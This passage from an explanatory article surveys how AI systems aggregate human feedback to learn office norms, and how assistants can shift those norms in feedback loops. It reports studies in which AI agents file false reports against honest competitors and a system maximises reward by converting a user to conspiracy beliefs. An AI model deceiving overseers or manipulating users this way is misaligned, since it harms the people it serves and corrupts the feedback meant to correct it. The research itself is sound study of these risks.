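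NUTMEG instead estimates a separate correct label for each group, along with each rater's reliability. Its reliability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer using MACE could wrongly conclude that competent raters were doing poor work.

The method needs each rater's group as an input, although a developer could try to infer groups from how people rate. It also needs enough ratings from the minority. Each item in the test had five ratings, so about a third of items would have had none from the minority (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This is the main reason NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority.

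### Peer prediction

Another approach is to reward raters for honesty even though nobody can check their answers. Peer prediction scores a rater by how well their answer predicts another rater's.

Suppose raters report a breach in 10 per cent of emails. When one rater notices a breach, a second rater has a 40 per cent chance of reporting one too. A rater paid for agreement would earn more on average by reporting no breach, because the second rater will probably report none.

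Peer prediction removes this incentive by using each rater's answer to forecast what a second rater will say. If the first rater says "breach", the system forecasts a 40 per cent chance that the second will say the same. If the first rater says "fine", the forecast chance of "breach" is about 7 per cent. The first rater's score is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the second rater's actual answer. A rater who has noticed a breach can expect an average score of −0.67 for reporting it and −1.12 for hiding it.

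The basic method assumes that raters start with the same expectations, that the system knows these expectations, and that the other rater is honest. If every rater called every email "fine", each would score −0.07, which is better than honest raters can expect. Later versions compare answers across several tasks, partly to remove this reward for agreeing regardless of what the emails say.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method scores a model's answer by how much that answer helps other models predict the answers of a third group, so a developer can compare models without trustworthy labels.

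### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The system then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

score = log(share who gave the answer / share people predicted)

The predicted share is a type of average called a geometric mean. People also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 30 per cent of staff say they don't mind a colleague saying "Ruth" to a client, but the staff predicted 20 per cent. That answer scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The majority's answer scores log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

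People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who doesn't mind "Ruth" will usually expect colleagues to underestimate how many people agree. Under the truth serum's assumptions, answering honestly gives people the best expected score even if they believe they are in the minority. Krupka and Weber's method instead pays people for matching the most common answer. It is better for learning what a group thinks its norm is, while the truth serum is better for learning what people privately think of that norm.

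Unlike basic peer prediction, the truth serum doesn't require the system to know people's starting beliefs. It does assume a large group whose members share the same starting beliefs, answer honestly, and draw the same conclusions about others if they hold the same opinion. The last assumption may fail in an office, where a newcomer and a long-serving employee may both dislike "Ruth" but have very different ideas of what their colleagues think.

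Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the scoring by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, and the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. However, recognising a brand is simpler than judging a norm, and the method needs both an answer and a prediction for every question. It could work in a survey, but a thumbs-down supplies no prediction.

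### Bridging opposed viewpoints

Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts on X, uses a bridging algorithm to find notes that people with opposed viewpoints both rate well. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). As *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes, the algorithm predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

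Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u measures how generous the rater is, and i_n measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from who rated which notes alike, without being told what the sides are.

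Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater, and 80 per cent of raters have a viewpoint of +0.6 and the rest have −0.6.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness regardless of viewpoint (i_n) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Viewpoint factor (f_n) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from the larger group | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Predicted rating from the smaller group | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Average rating | 0.79 | 0.79 |

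The notes have the same average rating, but only Note A can appear under the post. X's main rule requires i_n to be at least 0.40 and f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

For norms, this rule would favour whatever both formal and informal offices tolerate, such as "our head of department". It would reject both "Ruth" and "Dr Keller" if each strongly divided the offices, although each is the correct form of address somewhere. A developer who wants to learn local norms should therefore keep the product of viewpoints, which shows which side accepts what, as well as the general score.

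### What bridging has achieved and what it misses

X replaced a form of majority voting with bridging at the end of February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the change. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new algorithm. Independent evaluators scored notes from the later period higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance. Other changes to the platform may also have contributed to these results.

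The demand for broad agreement makes the system slow. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. One cause is a statistical penalty that pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings:

i_n = average remaining approval × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and "remaining approval" is the part of each rating left after subtracting the general level, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. The formula works like partial pooling with a global average of zero. A note with an average remaining approval of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold, and one with 0.45 needs 72. Laprevotte found that about a third of the notes that failed only because they missed this threshold had good enough ratings but too few of them.

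Small communities are at a disadvantage for the same reason. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X published 7.8 per cent of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9 per cent of notes overall. Greek notes typically received 19 ratings, about half as many as other notes. Adjusting for this difference raised the Greek rate to 11.7 per cent, so the shortage of raters explained most of the gap.

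The algorithm also measures disagreement on only one scale, which roughly matches left and right in politics. Using 212.9 million ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those least divisive on the second scale, but only 11.7 per cent of the most divisive. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and adding the second scale would not by itself have led X to publish them. But with only one scale, the system can't record where their supporters fall on the second.

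People's norms probably vary along more than two dimensions. Two offices might agree about titles but disagree about jokes, and a single scale of formality would hide that disagreement.

### Identity checks and limits on influence

All these methods are less reliable if one person can pose as many people. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, found that small coordinated groups could sometimes make it look as if people with opposing views agreed. X has several defences against this, but each has a drawback.

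- **Phone verification:** contributors need a phone number from a trusted carrier. Stricter checks would make fake accounts more expensive but also exclude legitimate contributors. A phone number could also reveal who rated what if the records leaked, which might discourage an employee from reporting a manager's behaviour.
- **Limits on the most active raters:** X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings. This can delay good notes that enthusiasts found first.
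- **Support from both sides:** a published note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. In a firm of eight people, that would require everyone to take part and the two sides to be equal in size.
- **Sampled raters:** X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and blocks a note if their ratings give a very different score from the ratings as a whole. People can still rate whatever they like, but X has to persuade enough of the contributors it asks to answer.

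A developer can also cap each person's influence. In the earlier example of federated averaging, ten heavy users out of 100 supplied 85 per cent of the reactions. If the developer counted at most 20 reactions from each person, their share would fall to 18 per cent. To work, the cap needs some kind of identity check that stops heavy users from opening more accounts.

### Learning from conflicting testimony

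Sometimes people state a norm instead of rating an example. Olson and Kenneth Forbus have developed a formal account of how to combine such statements when they conflict.

In one example, a friend in a quiet library tells a visitor to an island that people there don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, a barista whose boss has just scolded them shouts at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor estimates how reliable each statement is by asking, "How often would I say what I really believed in that situation?" The answer might be 90 per cent for the friend and 30 per cent for the barista, who was under pressure.

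| Whose statement is reliable | Probability | After removing the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 27% | Impossible |
| Only the friend's | 63% | 86% |
| Only the barista's | 3% | 4% |
| Neither | 7% | 10% |

The visitor therefore has 86 per cent support for the belief that the islanders don't require shoes. The friend didn't say whether shoes are optional or forbidden, so the method doesn't divide the 86 per cent between the two.

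In this account, the learner always keeps some doubt about each speaker, so no one person can overrule everyone else. Considering the same statement twice also adds no support. One person could still make many separate statements, so Olson and Forbus suggest counting only each speaker's most recent one.

An AI system has no experience of fearing a boss, so it has no obvious way to answer the visitor's question about honesty. The calculation also excludes the 27 per cent of cases in which both speakers are reliable. Both speakers could be telling the truth if the café and the library have different norms, and the learner would then need to treat the two places as separate contexts.

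### AI agents that report each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied testimony from more hostile sources. In three simulations, AI agents competed to sell products on social media, answer chatbot users' questions, or catch fish from a shared lake. Each agent could report others for breaking the rules, and half the agents were badly behaved. The researchers trained some of the badly behaved agents on bad advice and insecure code, and instructed others to win at all costs or to misuse the reports.

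If every report led to immediate removal, bad agents could get rid of honest competitors by making false reports. Even agents whose training had nothing to do with reporting did this in the social media and chatbot simulations. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

The researchers compared five ways of handling reports across 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. A score of 1 means a method was no better than chance at removing bad agents rather than good ones.

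| Response to a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Have a small language model check the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check it, and remove the reporter if it seems false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Check it only when the reporters' combined reputation is high enough | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Do the same, but make each further false report cost more reputation | 1.77 | 4.47 |

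Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that lied constantly, but it also punished honest agents for occasional mistakes. The last method was the most consistent, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It calculates reputation as:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + c × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of confirmed reports, f is the number of false ones, and c sets how severe the penalty is. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. If c is 3, an agent with two confirmed and two false reports has a reputation of 29 per cent, and one with ten of each has 7 per cent. If false reports counted the same as confirmed ones, the second agent would have a reputation of 52 per cent and could keep mixing lies with accurate reports.

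These checks rely on written rules. The small language model compared each agent's behaviour with a list of rules that all the agents had received. No such list exists for tacit norms, and a checker based only on the majority's customs would reject honest reports from anyone with different customs. Escalating penalties would then silence those people faster.

### Filtering out error or dissent

Suppose careless raters agree with the majority's labels half the time, while raters from formal offices agree 60 per cent of the time because they object to every use of a first name. Each person rates 20 randomly chosen emails. If the developer removes everyone who agrees with the majority on 11 or fewer, about 75 per cent of the careless raters and 40 per cent of the formal ones will be removed. A lower cut-off would keep more of the formal raters, but also more of the careless ones.

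*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in two real datasets where other checks had already identified the spammers. Common filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, and removing more than about 5 per cent of raters made the remaining data less representative. Spammers made up 15 and 19 per cent of the raters, so a filter that stops at 5 per cent must leave most of them in. The filters also targeted the wrong behaviour, since most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of clicking at random.

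Rewarding agreement can suppress dissent even if the developer removes nobody. In September 2022, X began requiring new contributors to build a record of agreeing with the system's final verdicts before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters with the minority viewpoint then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. X changed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time, so the requirement may not explain the whole shift.

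Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the rater's generosity and viewpoint, then gives more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to the predictions. Someone who clicks at random therefore loses influence, but someone who objects to every first name keeps theirs because they are predictable. On Community Notes data, the method reduced the median prediction error by 28 per cent and the mean error by about 6 per cent.

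But a spammer who always gives the same answer can be predictable too, and so can a group of colleagues who all insist that Dr Keller likes to be called "Madam Director". The colleagues' ratings would look much like those of an honest minority, because both groups agree among themselves and disagree with everyone else. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether anyone in the office addresses Dr Keller that way.

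## When the system changes the norms it learns from

Honest, well-informed raters can still mislead a developer if the system has already changed what they find normal. Suppose an assistant drafts most of an office's emails to clients and always addresses Ruth Keller as "Dr Keller". Staff see the title every day and come to expect it, so "Ruth" starts to look wrong to people who once had no objection. They give "Ruth" a thumbs-down, and the developer trains the next version on their ratings.

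### The loop in numbers

Let h be the share of staff who prefer the title in emails to clients, and m the share of the assistant's emails that use it. Each round has two steps:

odds that the assistant uses the title = (odds that a member of staff prefers it)^(1/β)

new h = h + a × (m − h)

The first step follows from the earlier formulas for reward models and reinforcement learning, if every version starts from a model that uses titles half the time. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. In the second step, a is how far people move towards the assistant's behaviour in each round.

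Suppose 60 per cent of staff prefer the title at first and a is 0.2. If β is 1, the assistant matches the average. If β is 0.5, it squares the odds, raising them from 1.5 to 2.25, and uses the title 69 per cent of the time.

| Round | Matching assistant | Staff afterwards | Exaggerating assistant | Staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 72% | 64% |
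| 3 | 60% | 60% | 76% | 66% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 83% | 72% |

After ten rounds with the exaggerating assistant, 86 per cent of staff prefer the title, although nobody has given them a reason to. The value of a is invented, and in a real office clients and friends would influence staff too. If those influences pulled the share back towards 60 per cent as strongly as the assistant pulled it away, it would settle at 75 per cent.

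A matching assistant keeps the average stable but can still erase differences between groups. Suppose it serves two offices of equal size, where 90 per cent of staff prefer titles in one and 30 per cent in the other, and it matches their joint average of 60 per cent. After five rounds, the gap between the offices shrinks from 60 points to about 20. A developer who monitored only the average would see no change.

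Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured one round of a feedback loop in which an AI system exaggerates a human bias and passes it back to people. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65 per cent of the time. New participants, who started at 49.9 per cent, then saw the network's answer after giving their own. By the last block of trials, they answered "more sad" 61 per cent of the time before seeing the network's answer. The bias did not grow when people took the network's place.

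Noise in the training data caused much of the exaggeration. A network trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias reproduced that bias exactly. When the labels were random apart from the same small bias, the network answered "more sad" every time, because that was the best single guess. Diffuse feedback is also noisy, so a system that always picks the most likely answer could turn a slight preference for addressing people by title into a universal rule. However, the face task had measurable correct answers, unlike most questions of manners, and the researchers did not train a second network on the altered judgments.

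### Outdated feedback

A system can also fall behind a norm that has changed for other reasons. Suppose a developer collects 100 reactions a month for ten months. In the first eight months, 80 per cent favour the title. Then a new generation of clients arrives, and in the last two months only 30 per cent favour it. The pooled figure is 70 per cent, so the assistant keeps using the title, which most people now find stiff.

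Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, looked for this kind of lag in broad cultural values. They compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with more than two decades of World Values Survey data from 40 countries. The models generally placed countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, but tended to lag several years behind them. They also understated how much values had changed and rarely reproduced cases where a country had reversed direction.

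More encouragingly, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest survey wave better than earlier ones. It suggests that feedback from present-day annotators may be one reason. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can be closest to the latest wave and still lag behind it. Neither study separates the effect of old feedback from that of old pretraining text.

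An outdated assistant may also slow down its users. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's values, and its influence draws the user back towards that average. Meanwhile, users try to adapt to changing circumstances. If circumstances change at a steady speed v and everyone in a group moves together, their equations imply that users trail behind by:

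(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here w is how quickly people adapt on their own, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If v is 1 point a month and w is 0.2, people without assistants trail by 5 points. With an assistant for which α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, people trail by 15 points. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the gap to 7 points.

Users may not notice the problem. In the model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user can remain satisfied with an assistant that is as out of date as they are. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Their model assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, which is easier to accept for a norm about infection control than for one about titles.

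### When the assistant's behaviour becomes the evidence

Faster updating helps with lag, but not if the assistant supplies most of the behaviour that people observe. Suppose staff use the title in only 30 per cent of the emails they write themselves, while the assistant drafts 80 per cent of all emails and uses the title in 95 per cent of its drafts. About 82 per cent of all emails then say "Dr Keller", and a newcomer would reasonably conclude that the office expects it.

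This could sustain a norm that few people want. Staff who would prefer "Ruth" may each underestimate how many colleagues agree. Bicchieri's landlords in Oregon made the same mistake, but here the assistant causes it. The developer would find plenty of recent, consistent feedback in favour of titles.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a mathematical account of a related error, in which people and an AI system count the same evidence twice. Users tell the system what they believe, the system combines their beliefs, and users treat its answer as independent confirmation. Their greater confidence then feeds into the next answer. In a group of N − 1 users and one system, the loop amplifies itself if:

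(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is the weight the system gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the system's. With 100 users, the threshold is passed if both weights are slightly above 0.1. The group then becomes confident in a false answer, even though every user continues to receive accurate private evidence. Below the threshold, beliefs converge on the truth. The threshold is less demanding than it looks for large N, but the researchers note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

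They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the group's beliefs. On all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum, views converged near one end of the scale. In a run about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, for example, opinions started divided and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. The agents were copies of one model with instructions about how much to trust the authority, so real people might resist more.

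For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' messages were in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Over a year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, which fits the idea that newer versions fed users' own views back to them. Six analyses that followed individual heavy users all showed a fall after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

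The researchers call this early evidence, because something else could have changed on the same dates. The data also show what people chose to talk about, not which norms they held. The mathematical result holds under its assumptions, but the claim that chatbots are locking in a society's norms is still a conjecture.

### Whether AI use makes people more alike

Experiments have measured parts of the loop more directly. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. This resembles the example of the two offices, except that most of the change was in the Indian participants' writing.

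In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive AI use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent rise in essays that took no side. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with.

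A second test, which avoids that problem, used 86 student essays from 2021 and the students' own revisions. The students had changed their essays in many directions, while three language models moved the same essays in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. Similarly, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI use made the writing more uniform but left the core content intact.

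People also pick up a chatbot's words when they speak. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended with recordings up to April 2026) analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used often, rose to about 44 per cent above the expected level. The paper also reports an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent had noticed the pattern.

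The use of "delve" later declined, and in science and technology podcasts it fell below the expected level. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it was known as an AI word, and newer models also used it less. So people can break the loop when they recognise the system's influence. That is harder with a habit such as using titles, which doesn't look like it comes from AI.

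Chatbots can change moral judgments too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also found that users moved towards the moral outlook researchers had given a model. Neither experiment shows that ordinary chatbot use makes a population's judgments more alike.

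Behaviour may also change without norms changing. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) warns that people carrying over habits from machines does not show that the habits have become institutions. To show that a norm had changed, researchers would need to find that people now expect the new behaviour of one another and object when others don't follow it.

The loop can drive communities apart. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. As a deliberate stress test, they made one copy's audience 90 per cent Democratic and the other's 90 per cent Republican. The copies then gave different answers to 12 to 41 per cent of new questions on which the parties disagreed, depending on the model family. An earlier experiment found that Republicans were more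 likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, so users already sort themselves by party to some extent.

Drawing both copies' feedback from the whole population reduced the disagreement from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent in a smaller test. But pooled feedback also pulls the two offices towards one average. A developer therefore has to decide which differences between communities are worth keeping.

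### Which judgment should count

Suppose an employee prefers "Ruth" in January, uses the assistant for a year, and prefers "Dr Keller" in December. The assistant has failed by the January standard but succeeded by the December one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a formal model where a system's actions can change how a person evaluates them.

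In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them and maximises the total, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is a net gain.

Judging everything by Bob's final view makes this worse, because the system is fully rewarded for changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles this case, because people rate a response after it may have persuaded them. Judging by only his initial view protects Bob from conversion in this example. But if he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. Retraining might not help, because Bob would still endorse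 the beliefs the system had maintained.

Another option is to use the views Bob would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it gives no credit for good influence, such as a tutor's, and someone has to estimate what those views would have been. The most cautious option accepts an action only if every version of Bob prefers the result to having no system. Often the only way to meet that standard is to do nothing. The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

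Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could extend to changing social norms, but leave that for future work. Norms add a difficulty because one employee's change of mind alters what colleagues can expect. Neither the judgment made in January nor the one made in December is automatically right. How the change came about matters, as does whether people would accept it if they knew the assistant's part in it.

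### Discounting old feedback

The simplest remedy for lag is to give recent reactions more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each comparison's influence on training by γ^age, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the ten-month example, if γ is 0.5 and the latest month has an age of zero, the estimated preference for titles falls from 70 to about 42 per cent, so the assistant would switch to first names. However, 1,000 reactions then provide only about as much statistical information as 300 equally weighted ones, which is a serious loss for a norm that people rarely react to.

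Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with artificial changes in preference, such as a gradual shift from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. In that test, discounting raised accuracy on current preferences from around 55 per cent to over 60 per cent, and it raised accuracy by as much as 20 points after some sudden changes. It did no harm when preferences stayed the same. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

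Discounting older reactions doesn't distinguish a real change in norms from the assistant's own influence. It could even speed up the feedback loop, because the most recent reactions come from people who have used the assistant longest.

### Feedback from people outside the loop

A developer could also collect judgments from people who do not use the assistant, but the recurrence suggests that this would only partly limit the drift unless the developer also corrected the assistant's exaggeration. If half the feedback came from non-users who stayed at 60 per cent, users would settle at 90 per cent instead of approaching 100. Even if all of it did, the assistant would use titles 69 per cent of the time and users would drift towards that figure.

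Non-users may be more useful for measurement. If users and non-users once agreed about titles and now differ, the assistant is a possible cause. But people who avoid AI may differ in other ways, and they still receive emails it drafted. For this reason, Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent of AI. Randomly assigning some people to a different version of the assistant would allow a fairer comparison, and Qiu and colleagues note that AI companies are well placed to run such experiments.

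Another approach is to record where a judgment came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that merely repeated an AI's earlier output. In a simulated loop, this reduced drift by 65 to 77 per cent for one model family and 79 to 91 per cent for another. The simulation labelled every report's origin, but an employee who has come to prefer "Dr Keller" may not know that the preference came from the assistant.

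### Revising a norm openly

An office could also discuss the norm and announce a decision. If staff agree that from March they can call clients by their first names, the developer knows that reactions from before then no longer apply and doesn't have to wait for new ones to outweigh them. A private vote beforehand would show whether most people had been following a custom they disliked. The public bodies that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose could do the same for larger communities.

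*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) studies models that predict ordinary people's legal judgments. For norms that nobody has reviewed, it recommends stating the date a model's knowledge ends and avoiding the model's use where attitudes are changing quickly.

Open revision is practical for only a few contested norms, because offices will not meet to discuss every form of address. The people who vote may also have learned their preferences from the assistant. But they could at least hear that "Dr Keller" became standard because of a drafting tool, and decide whether to keep it. Researchers have not yet tested whether such a process weakens the loop.
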